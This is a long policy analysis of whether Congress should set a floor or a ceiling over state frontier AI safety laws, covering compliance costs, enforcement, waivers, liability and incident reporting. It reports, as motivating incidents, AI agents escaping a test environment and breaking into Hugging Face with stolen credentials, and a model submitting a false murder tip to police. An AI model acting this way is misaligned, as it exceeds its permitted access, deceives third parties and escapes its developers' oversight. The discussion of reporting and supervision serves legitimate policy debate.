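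How much a ceiling would save depends on how much work a developer can reuse. Suppose it costs a developer *c* to comply with one state's law, and each further state adds a fraction *d* of that amount. Complying with *n* states then costs

*c* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*d*]

If each additional state adds 5% of the cost of complying in one state (*d* = 5%), complying in three states costs 10% more than in one, and complying in fifty costs about three and a half times as much. If every state requires its own safety test and accepts no other state's results, *d* is close to 100%, and complying in ten states costs about ten times as much as in one. The present laws mostly require documents that a developer can reuse, so *d* is probably small. It could rise if California's planned safety standards or New Jersey's testing bill requires particular tests.

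A ceiling also replaces *c* with the cost of the federal rule. With three states and a *d* of 5%, a developer would pay more under a ceiling if the federal rule cost over 10% more than a single state's. The FRONTIER Act would probably exceed that threshold for the largest developers, because it requires an outside assessment every six months. A developer might still prefer a ceiling, mainly to protect itself from what other states might do later.

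Neither CCIA's comparison nor the January letter estimates the cost of complying with a frontier law. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth rather than compliance costs. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, many of which regulate businesses that use AI. A hospital that adopts an AI product has no duties under SB 53, so repealing SB 53 would do little to speed adoption.

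The January letter argues that small companies suffer most because they can't absorb the cost of complying with many laws. That may well be true of laws on hiring or lending, but it is a poor argument against the frontier laws, which put their heavier duties on the largest companies. CCIA itself had complained three months earlier that California and New York were giving too little attention to risky models from smaller developers.

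### One state's rules and other states' voters

In a 1932 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of state power often quote him but tend to leave out those last words, as the law professors Issacharoff and Sharkey pointed out in *Backdoor Federalization* (2006). When one state's policy affects people elsewhere, those people can't vote out the officials responsible. Issacharoff and Sharkey argued that the Supreme Court had used its preemption cases to protect the national market from costs that states impose on each other.

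Americans for Prosperity and its allies apply this argument to AI. They say a few states could set national standards, which "undermines democratic accountability". This could happen, because a developer would find it very hard to train a separate model for each state. A California rule on training would therefore reach users in Texas, who have no vote in California.

But the same reasoning applies to states that regulate too little. If Texas has no frontier law and a model escapes from a laboratory there, Californians bear part of the risk and can't vote in Texas. Issacharoff and Sharkey's concern about companies "shielded by other states' claims of sovereignty" applies here at least as well. A federal floor would address harm from lax states. Only a ceiling would also stop a strict state from imposing costs on the others, so the choice depends partly on which problem is larger.

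Under the laws now in force, lax regulation seems to be a larger problem than strict regulation. A Texan whose AI provider complies with California's SB 53 may pay slightly more for the service, but can read the provider's safety framework for free. Theft or loss of control of a model could do far more harm than that added cost. That would change if California required an expensive training method that made models worse or delayed them for everyone.

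*Living Under Someone Else's Law*, an essay in the political magazine Democracy Journal, offers a different defense of spillovers. It accepts that they have real costs, but argues that they make people who live among the like-minded deal with their opponents and look for common ground. This is little comfort to someone who objects to the law in question. But people in other states have a remedy, since their representatives in Congress can override California. So far those representatives haven't agreed to do so, and many of their states' attorneys general have written to ask them not to. Those letters are only weak evidence of what voters want, because attorneys general also have an interest in keeping their powers.

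### Do national security and expertise require a single rule?

An evaluator may need classified information about how nerve agents work to judge whether a model could help someone build one, and few state officials have access to that information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before release, including for national security risks. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which no state could have done.

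This is a good argument for having the federal government test models for dangerous capabilities. It is a weaker argument for displacing current state laws, under which officials check whether a company published a framework and followed it, without having to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. California's whistleblower protections don't depend on classified information either.

Incident reports offer the best security argument for a ceiling. A developer may have to describe the same security failure to four state offices, and each copy gives spies or criminals another chance to learn about the weakness. A single secure federal channel would reduce that risk. If a valid federal order required secrecy about an incident, ordinary conflict preemption would override a state duty to disclose it even without a ceiling.

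A similar issue is that only a limited number of people can evaluate frontier models well, and developers compete to hire them. If many states tried to build their own testing teams, most teams would probably be weak, and they would repeat each other's work on the same few models. One federal team could examine all the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act would add licensed private verifiers, which Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed as a way to build capacity outside the executive branch.

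A ceiling would not by itself add technical staff to the federal government, however. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. A bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would write CAISI into law, but according to the Washington Legal Foundation, the bill would have CAISI help agencies develop voluntary practices. States can also regulate without large technical staffs. Illinois will require developers to pay outside auditors, and a state could rely on CAISI's results if the federal government shared them. The expertise argument is much stronger if a state has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, as California may have to under its planned standards.

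### Would a ceiling help the country compete with China?

The Trump administration has made winning the AI race, particularly against China, a central policy aim, and it sees burdensome state laws as an obstacle. The January letter also warned that fragmented rules put the United States at a disadvantage.

How much a rule delays a developer depends on what it requires, whichever government wrote it. Publishing a framework takes very little time from the engineers who train models. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessments and its power to halt a dangerous model could cause longer delays than anything the states now require, so a supporter of that bill can't consistently object to SB 53 on the grounds that it slows the race.

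The competitiveness argument for a ceiling is stronger when applied to future state laws. If ten states could each delay a release while they ran their own tests, American developers might lose months to rivals that faced no such tests. But some safety rules help American developers compete. A foreign rival that steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of developing it, so requiring developers to guard their weights protects the American lead.

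### What would each side get from a bargain?

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give developers clear national rules in exchange for binding duties. In the announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Lori Trahan), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Congress made a similar deal in 2003, when lenders accepted new consumer protections because they needed Congress to renew the ceilings on state credit reporting laws.

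Many safety advocates liked the offer. The Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had criticized the June draft, as calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for using a coherent federal standard to oversee the few companies at the frontier. Encode AI, which later signed the Senate letter in favor of a floor, called the bill a step in the right direction.

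Evidence of industry support for the bill is harder to find. None of the nine organizations that Lori Trahan's office quoted develops AI models, and CCIA was not among them. In September, the office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) said that "industry stakeholders" had endorsed the bill, but didn't name any. The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labor groups had opposed the June draft.

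In the bill as introduced, the ceiling on state laws would also apparently take effect at once, while developers would have a year before their first audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Delaying the ceiling would close this initial gap, but it would not help if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal safety duties, because developers would still have uniform rules and would lose little from the lack of enforcement.

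Another possible deal would trade preemption for something unrelated to frontier safety. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported in June that the White House and Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in return for support for child online safety legislation. Parents might gain from that trade, but if Congress displaced the state frontier laws and passed only child safety rules in return, neither state nor federal law would require developers to publish a safety framework.

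Many state officials would want any bargain to include at least a substantive federal framework. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general conceded that federal inaction risks creating a patchwork of state laws, but said that a broad moratorium without such a framework would only make known risks worse. Under Trahan's later proposal for a floor, developers would take on the federal duties and still face stricter state laws in future. That is a worse deal for them, and they may put more effort into defeating it.

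### How likely is a weak or unenforced federal rule?

The Senate letter expresses a fear that Congress will "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The White House has given some reason for that fear by asking for a minimally burdensome standard. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might order a process for proving future models with major security implications safe before release. According to CSIS, the order it issued in June created only a voluntary program.

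A federal rule can also be stronger than state rules, as the FRONTIER Act would be on most points for the largest developers. A floor would then matter mainly if Congress weakened the bill before passing it or if its rules became outdated.

A strong rule can still fail if nobody enforces it. Under the executive order of December 2025, several agencies had until March 11 to act against state AI laws, and only the Justice Department met the deadline. The president wanted this work done, so hostility to the task can't explain the delay. The agencies may have lacked staff or found that the law gave them little basis to act. Either problem could also slow a new office that had to license verifiers, write regulations and inspect developers.

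States could help enforce federal rules without being allowed to write stricter ones. The 26 attorneys general asked for the power to enforce federal protections, and the FRONTIER Act would give them much of it. A ceiling combined with state enforcement addresses the worry that the federal government will ignore violations, but it doesn't help if the federal rule permits something dangerous, because an attorney general would have no violation to sue over.

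### Which government can adapt faster?

State officials often cite the pace of AI as a reason to leave them free to act. Washington's attorney general made this argument against the ten-year moratorium, and since then the states have changed their rules quickly. California replaced a vetoed bill with a new law within a year. New York rewrote RAISE three months after the governor signed it, and Illinois added an audit requirement that neither state had. Congress, by contrast, overrode stricter state rules on email advertising 23 years ago and still lets advertisers email anyone who has not opted out.

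Federal law doesn't have to be so rigid. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, said of the FRONTIER Act that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He and Hammond argue that verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes, without a new act of Congress. This is plausible for testing methods, but verifiers couldn't change the parts of the bill that Congress would fix in the statute, such as the size threshold that officials may raise but never lower.

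An incident in the summer of 2026 tested how governments respond. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new rules, and ten House members urged their leaders to act on the "warning shots". By early December, neither California's planned standards nor the FRONTIER Act was in force.

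California, then, was only somewhat quicker than Congress, partly because its governor could give orders to his own agencies without a new statute. Quick responses can also be bad ones, as when Georgia's first mortgage law drove lenders away and the legislature had to narrow it within months. If thirty states responded to the same AI incident at once, they might well prescribe thirty different tests. A floor leaves states free to make such mistakes, but under a ceiling everyone has to wait for Congress to fix any mistake in the federal law.

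Acting after an incident also helps less if the first serious one kills many people. The ability to respond matters most for smaller incidents that give warning, and it works only if someone is required to report them.

### Are several enforcers harder to capture?

If only one agency can enforce a rule, a company that wants to escape the rule has to influence only that agency. The Comptroller of the Currency, for example, depended on fees from the national banks it exempted from state mortgage laws. California collects income tax from the staff of frontier AI developers, but officials in New York and Illinois have less to lose by suing a company in San Francisco. States also have enforcement powers that don't depend on AI statutes, though these can take time to have an effect. Tech Times reported that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, during the White House talks on preemption.

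The advantage of having several enforcers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four enforcers has a 50% chance of failing to act on a serious violation. If these chances are independent, all four fail only 6% of the time:

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

Now suppose that in 30% of cases the developer hides the evidence from everyone. In the remaining cases each enforcer fails independently two times in seven, so that its overall chance of failing is still 50%. The chance that all four fail is

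0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)⁴ ≈ 0.30

Adding enforcers protects well against lobbying or neglect in a single office, but it can't make up for missing information. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections would do more to provide that information. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than most state laws on audits and incident reports, but it has no whistleblower protections.

More enforcers also raise the chance of an unreasonable lawsuit. If each of four enforcers has a 5% chance of suing over something trivial, the chance that at least one will is about 19%. The states' present penalties are too small for this to threaten a large developer, but the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would make the risk more serious.

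### Did state laws push Congress to act?

In *Against Preemption*, Roderick Hills (2007) argued for state power regardless of whether state laws are good. He argued that Congress tends to avoid controversial issues, but has to address them when businesses regulated by states come to it for relief. Because businesses have a steadier reason to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it, Hills wanted businesses to bear the burden of getting a law passed. He therefore proposed that courts find preemption only where Congress has clearly stated it. His argument was about how judges read statutes, but it also bears on what Congress should put in them.

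Events in 2025 fit the first part of Hills's account. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted, and industry groups went to Congress. They first got a proposed moratorium with no federal rule, which would have taken the issue off state agendas without putting it on the federal one. Opponents campaigned against it in public, as Hills said such groups tend to do, and the Senate removed it. The White House asked for a national standard only after that. Hills's mechanism seems to work only when businesses can't get preemption without accepting a federal rule.

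State laws also supplied much of the content of the federal bills. CSIS says the state laws' core elements are inspiring a possible federal law.

Hills's account explains less of what happened after April 2026. Bullock dates the shift in the debate to the announcement of Mythos, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave more than one reason for the bill. Peters wanted to avoid a patchwork, while Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". The House members who wrote to their leaders in September, including Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, cited the OpenAI attack. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, had in June denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Business pressure is also an unlikely reason for Trahan to replace the ceiling with a floor.

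State laws probably explain why Congress was already discussing preemption when the incidents began, and the incidents explain why the later bills contain serious duties. We can't test which mattered more. If Hills is even partly right, though, a permanent ceiling has a drawback that comparing the rules would miss. Once states can no longer regulate a subject, businesses have no reason to ask Congress to revisit it, and an outdated federal rule may stay in place for decades.

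### Which historical comparisons carry over?

The record in privacy, car emissions and banking applies to frontier AI only in part, because the companies and the harms are different.

| What happened | Does it apply to frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Companies began to notify people nationwide of data breaches after California required it | Mostly. Developers can publish one framework for every state, but can still limit incident reports to the states that require them. |
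| Strict consent rules, more than differences between states, slowed hospitals' use of electronic records | Yes, as a reason to ask whether a cost comes from strictness or from variety. |
| A national rule on spam did little to reduce it | Partly. Regulators can find frontier developers much more easily than spammers, but a rule still needs enforcement. |
| California tried car standards before the rest of the country | Partly. California has led again, but without decades of expertise. |
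| The federal fuel economy standard for cars barely changed for 20 years | Yes, where Congress writes a threshold into the statute. |
| Carmakers could offset cleaner cars in strict states with dirtier ones elsewhere | No. AI duties apply to each developer or model, with no average to meet. |
| South Dakota's interest rules reached cardholders in every state | Not under present law. It would if Congress let developers follow only their home state's rules. |
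| Mortgage terms got worse after a federal agency displaced state lending laws | Partly, as a warning about removing state rules before adequate federal ones are working. |

Supporters of a floor should use the mortgage comparison most carefully. Many lenders made home loans, contracts could differ between Georgia and Ohio, and most of the harm fell on borrowers and their neighborhoods. By contrast, only a few companies train frontier models, they offer much the same model everywhere, and an escaped model could do damage in any state. Those differences strengthen the case for some federal rule, but they don't settle whether it should be a ceiling, because a mistake in a uniform rule would also affect every state.

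The small number of developers also weakens the argument that states can serve as laboratories for policy. Economists could study breach laws and mortgage preemption because each at first applied to only some states or lenders, and because identity theft and default were common enough to measure. If a frontier developer follows Illinois's rule everywhere, researchers have no unaffected group to compare it with, and catastrophes are too rare for statistical comparison. Researchers can learn from state laws whether developers are able to comply with a duty and what compliance costs, but they will probably never be able to estimate statistically how many disasters the duty prevents.

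## How could a statute combine a national rule with a role for the states?

Congress has options between a pure floor and a pure ceiling. A statute can let one state go further than the rest, give a ceiling a start or end date, or treat some duties differently from others. It can also keep all the rules federal and let the states enforce them. These designs differ mainly in who must act before the states get any say, and they tend to fail when that person or body does not act.

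### A waiver that other states can copy

Congress could adapt the Clean Air Act's waiver for California with few changes. One clause would ban state rules on frontier models. Another would require a federal official to waive the ban for any state that had a frontier law in force by a given date, unless the official made one of a few listed findings. A third would let other states adopt exact copies of that state's rules.

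The cutoff date determines which states could write their own rules. A date of January 1, 2026, would admit only California. A date one year later would also admit New York and Illinois, and if all three wrote different rules, developers could face four standards, including the national one, instead of two.

For duties that a developer can't confine to one state, such as guarding a model's weights, California's rule would in practice apply nationwide. Under the waiver, developers would still be subject to California's legislation, though not to that of the other forty-nine states.

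The weak point of a waiver system is the federal official who decides whether to grant waivers. Successive administrations granted and withdrew California's waivers for vehicle emissions. A statute on frontier AI could provide that a waiver takes effect after 90 days unless the official refuses it in writing, that no later official can withdraw it, and that it does not count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. A later Congress could still repeal the waiver, but it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate.

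### A ceiling that expires

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have lifted its ceiling after three years. Such a provision takes one sentence to write, and the states regain their powers automatically unless Congress passes a new law. The deadline gives developers a reason to bargain, as a similar one did for lenders in 2003, though Congress then made the credit reporting ceilings permanent.

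Three years may be too short to learn whether the federal rules work. H.R. 9925 would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write licensing rules for verifiers. Reviewing the first applications might take another six months. The largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, which would have to report at least every six months. The first outside assessment could therefore arrive two and a half years after enactment. If the ceiling expired after three years, Congress would have six months to study the assessment and pass a new law.

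The states' old laws would probably revive when the ceiling lapsed. In *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to pass its alcohol ban again after Congress allowed the state to apply it to liquor shipped in from elsewhere. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have barred states from establishing a law or continuing it in effect, as well as from enforcing one. That wording could lead to a dispute about whether any old law was left to revive, and it would stop a legislature from preparing a replacement in advance.

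A clause that suspended only enforcement would avoid both problems. States could pass laws that take effect on the day the ceiling ends, and developers could see those laws well in advance.

### A ceiling that waits for the federal rules

Congress can also leave state laws in force until the federal ones are working, as the railroad safety statute does subject by subject. An AI statute could displace state rules on incident reporting once the federal reporting channel opens, on frameworks once developers have published their federal frameworks, and on audits once the first federal audits are complete.

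Someone has to determine when each of those things has happened. Starting the ceiling on a fixed date is simplest, but agencies run late. The Commerce Department missed its deadline for listing burdensome state AI laws by months, and if it were equally late in licensing verifiers, state audits would end before the federal assessments began. If the ceiling instead starts when an official certifies that the federal system is ready, an official who opposes state laws could certify an office with hardly any staff, and one who supports them could delay certification indefinitely.

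The test for preemption would be harder to manipulate if outsiders could check it. The statute could displace state audits only after every very large developer had published a summary of its first federal assessment. It could also restore the states' audit powers if a year passed without a new summary, in case a later administration let the federal system lapse.

### A ceiling on paperwork and a floor on safety measures

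A statute could also apply the ceiling only to documents. States could not require their own frameworks, forms or filing schedules, but they could require developers to take stricter precautions, such as keeping model weights in a more secure facility. Courts would decide whether a particular duty concerns documents or precautions.

A federal ceiling on paperwork would displace only part of some current state laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The ceiling would displace the duty to publish but could leave California free to punish a company for not following the framework it had published under federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum raised a similar difficulty with the June draft, noting that many state AI laws do not neatly separate a model's development from its deployment.

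Evidence is the harder problem, because a state enforcing a security standard needs records of what the developer did, and a demand for records looks like a paperwork requirement. The statute would have to let states see the federal filings and obtain internal records when they investigate a particular breach.

Developers would also get little from this bargain. It would spare them some duplicate documents that cost little to produce, but states could still impose conflicting safety tests. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring each state to accept the results of an equivalent test that a developer had already run elsewhere.

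### One filing for several governments

The three state laws already let officials accept compliance with some federal rules in place of state ones. Congress could make this automatic for incident reports by providing that a report to the Commerce Department satisfies any state duty to report the same event, as long as the state receives a copy. A state could still require reports of events that federal law doesn't cover.

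Congress has combined national standards with state licensing for loan originators, the people who arrange home loans. State regulators had built a shared online licensing system, and a 2008 federal law set minimum standards for state licenses and pressed every state to use the system. If a state failed to do so, a federal agency could license loan originators there itself. Applicants now file through one system, but each state still decides whether to grant its license.

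This works only if the accepted filing is good enough. If developers could choose which government's filing counted everywhere, they would have a reason to choose the least demanding one, much as banks moved their credit card business to South Dakota. Letting a state official reject inadequate filings prevents that but brings back some of the uncertainty. Listing in the statute what every report must contain would be a better safeguard. The savings are modest in any case, because this design removes duplicate reports but leaves different safety duties in place.

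### Federal rules with state enforcers

H.R. 9925 sets a ceiling but lets state attorneys general enforce its requirements if they have opted in to receive developers' reports. They could sue even if the Justice Department lost interest in frontier safety.

The opt-in clause could leave the states with no power to sue. Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to the regulations" that the Under Secretary issues, but the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" issue them. Without regulations, the states could have no recognized way to opt in. Changing "may" to "shall" would help. Letting attorneys general opt in by letter until the regulations exist would help more, because it would work even if the Under Secretary missed the deadline.

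The Justice Department could also take over a state's case and settle it on lenient terms. Once the department sues over the same violation, the bill suspends the state's suit, and the suspension ends only if a court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits". If a court entered the settlement as a final judgment, the state's case might therefore end too. Congress could let the state object to the settlement before the court approves it.

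### How the designs compare

| Design | Uniformity | Correcting errors | Resistance to a change of administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver for one state | at most two standards | one state can tighten a weak rule, and others can copy it | low, if officials can refuse or withdraw waivers |
| Expiring ceiling | full until it expires | states can act again after a known date | fairly high, since expiry needs no official |
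| Delayed ceiling | low at first, then full | states can correct a weak rule only before the ceiling starts | low after the start, unless state powers revive when federal enforcement stops |
| Paperwork ceiling, safety floor | high for documents, low for safety measures | states can tighten safety measures | moderate, since states may depend on federal filings |
| Accepted filings | one report, but different duties | states keep their powers | high if state officials decide, low if federal ones do |
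| State enforcement of federal rules | full on paper, though courts may differ | states can punish violations but not fix a weak rule | high if states can sue without federal permission |

None of these arrangements lets a state relax a federal rule that is too strict. To allow the rule to be relaxed, Congress would need to give the federal agency power to loosen it or let developers apply for exemptions.

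A statute can combine several of these designs, and some make up for each other's weaknesses. State enforcement does not fix an outdated federal rule, so an expiry date can be added to force Congress to reconsider it. A delayed start helps during the first two years, when the other two would do little. The combination would give developers less certainty, because they could not assume, when planning a model several years ahead, that the federal rule would still be the only one.

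### Could injured people still sue?

All of these designs concern duties that legislators or regulators set in advance. Someone harmed by a model may also sue under state law, usually by claiming that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. A verdict can work like a regulation, because a company that has paid damages will probably change what it does. In an early example, an AI safety group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

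Whether a federal safety rule blocks these claims depends on the rule's purpose, as two Supreme Court cases show. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) was a suit over a 1987 Honda without an airbag. The federal standard required only 10% of each carmaker's 1987 models to have airbags or some other automatic protection, with the share rising over the next few years. Regulators had considered requiring airbags in every car and decided against it, partly because they feared a public backlash. The Court held, five to four, that a jury could not in effect impose the requirement that regulators had rejected.

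The Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug entered an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. Wyeth replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three because an FDA regulation let Wyeth strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 assertion that its approvals preempted such suits.

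The federal rule in *Wyeth* was therefore a minimum that the company could exceed on its own, while the one in *Geier* was a compromise that a stricter duty would have upset. H.R. 9925 resembles *Wyeth* in that a developer writes its own safety framework and could add precautions at any time. But a licensed verifier decides whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier approved a model and a jury later found that the company should never have released it, the company would argue that the jury had upset a federal balance, as in *Geier*.

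#### What the bill would leave in place

Section 9 does not mention injury claims, but it might bar some of them. It bars any state "requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on developers in its three subject areas, and the Court has held that this word can include duties that courts enforce through damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court used that reading to dismiss a patient's suit over a burst heart catheter. Section 9 might cover a claim that a developer failed to warn the public about a model's abilities, because disclosure about those abilities is one of the three subjects, but it would not cover a claim that the developer guarded its weights carelessly.

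The exception for generally applicable laws should save both kinds of claim, since negligence law applies to everyone. But the exception begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9. It would not stop a developer from arguing that a lawsuit frustrates the verification system in section 5.

The injured person could reply with a good argument that Congress meant developers to remain liable, because the bill gives verifiers explicit immunity and gives developers none. To overcome a verifier's immunity, a victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand internal documents until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal. The exception to immunity would never cover property damage, so if a verifier lied about a model that then caused $2 billion in damage to computer systems, the owners of those systems could recover nothing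 from the verifier.

#### What a savings clause would have to say

The liability clause in the car safety statute did not save the driver's claim in *Geier*. A clause meant to preserve injury suits against AI developers would have to rule out the argument that defeated her. It might read:

> The requirements of this Act are minimum requirements. Nothing in this Act, in a regulation or order under it, or in a verifier's assessment bars a claim for damages under state common law or statutes. A state duty of care that is stricter than a federal requirement does not conflict with this Act or frustrate its purposes.

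The last sentence is the most important because it addresses obstacle preemption directly. Congress would probably want to add an exception for anything a federal order required the developer to do.

Preserving every claim would have drawbacks. In *Riegel*, the Court observed that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Juries in different states could also disagree about the same model, which would undo some of the uniformity a ceiling provides. And damages are a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it has. A compromise would let a developer show the jury a favorable assessment, or would presume that a developer with one had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Either rule would reward good safety work without making a verifier's approval a complete defense.

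### One false tip under four regimes

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area. The model was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

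The police website flagged the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. According to the police, Anthropic found the incident on September 28 and told them on October 7. ABC News reported that they called the delay "unacceptable". Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended behavior, some of it on government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and these cases much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It also said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

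The table shows what four legal regimes would have required if all had been fully in force at the time, though only California's frontier law was.

| Regime | Did the developer have to report the tip? | To whom, and by when? | Who could penalize silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | no | no one | no one |
| H.R. 9925 as introduced | probably not | if reportable, the Commerce Department by October 1 | if reportable, the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in |
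| Federal floor with the same duties | probably not, unless a state had added a duty | as above, plus any state deadline | as above, plus the state that added the duty |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | no | no one | no one |

The tip doesn't fit any of the incidents that the state laws list. Nobody stole the model's weights, nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police rather than its developer. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may also fall below the 10^26 threshold, in which case neither the state laws nor the federal bill would cover the incident.

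Suppose the model is above the threshold. H.R. 9925 makes any "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable, even if no one is injured, but does not define the phrase. One could argue that Anthropic lost control of its model when the model contacted the police without the company's knowledge. The better reading is probably that it did not, because the company could have stopped the model at any time and its instructions did not rule out using forms. If the phrase is read more broadly, every mistake an AI agent makes on someone else's website might count.

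If the tip did count, the 72 hours would have run from September 28, assuming that Anthropic understood that day what had happened. A report on October 7 would have been six days late and could have cost up to $6 million. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, a report on October 7 would have been on time in California, where the 15 days would not have expired until October 13.

Even then, nobody would have had to tell the Philadelphia police, because the bill requires alerting law enforcement only if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal report would have gone to the Commerce Department, with a copy to Pennsylvania's attorney general if that office had opted in.

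Under a moratorium, each company would have decided whether to give any notice. The 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Its supporters had shortened it from ten years to five before the Senate removed it. In October, Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) carried a headline about a White House mandate for AI companies to report security incidents. Such a mandate could partly fill the gap, but the government would need a statute or a contract to fine a company that didn't report. President Trump described the September accord with AI companies as "morally binding".

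General criminal law would probably survive under all four regimes, but it doesn't help much here. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense, but only if the person knows they have none. No one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

#### Scope comes before preemption

A floor and a ceiling would have had the same effect on the day of the incident, because no legislature had made this kind of event reportable. Preemption determines who can require reports of such events in the future. Pennsylvania could require AI developers to tell a public agency when a model sends the agency false information if federal law were a floor, but probably not under H.R. 9925. Section 9 reserves reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation" and other safety and security incidents to federal law, although the bill does not require developers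 to report such failures. The Under Secretary could ask for more detail in reports of critical incidents but could not make a new kind of incident reportable.

Pennsylvania might get around section 9 by writing a law that covers everyone who runs an AI agent rather than targeting developers. A company in Anthropic's position would then have to report as an operator, as a bank or a retailer would. Developers might still object that the law regulated their testing, but a rule that applied equally to every operator would have a good claim to the exception for general laws.

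A legislature would also have to decide which incidents developers must report. If every stray form required a report within 72 hours, officials could miss the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but this tip caused no such harm. A legislature could ask for a quarterly log of minor events and keep the 72-hour deadline for dangerous ones. It could also require the developer to notify those affected, as data-breach laws do, which would have addressed part of the police department's complaint.

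The rest of the complaint was about detection. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered what its model had done. A duty to review what agents do on outside websites could shorten those 72 days, which a deadline that starts with discovery cannot do. A state might be able to impose such a duty even under section 9, because it governs how a company supervises its models rather than what the company discloses.
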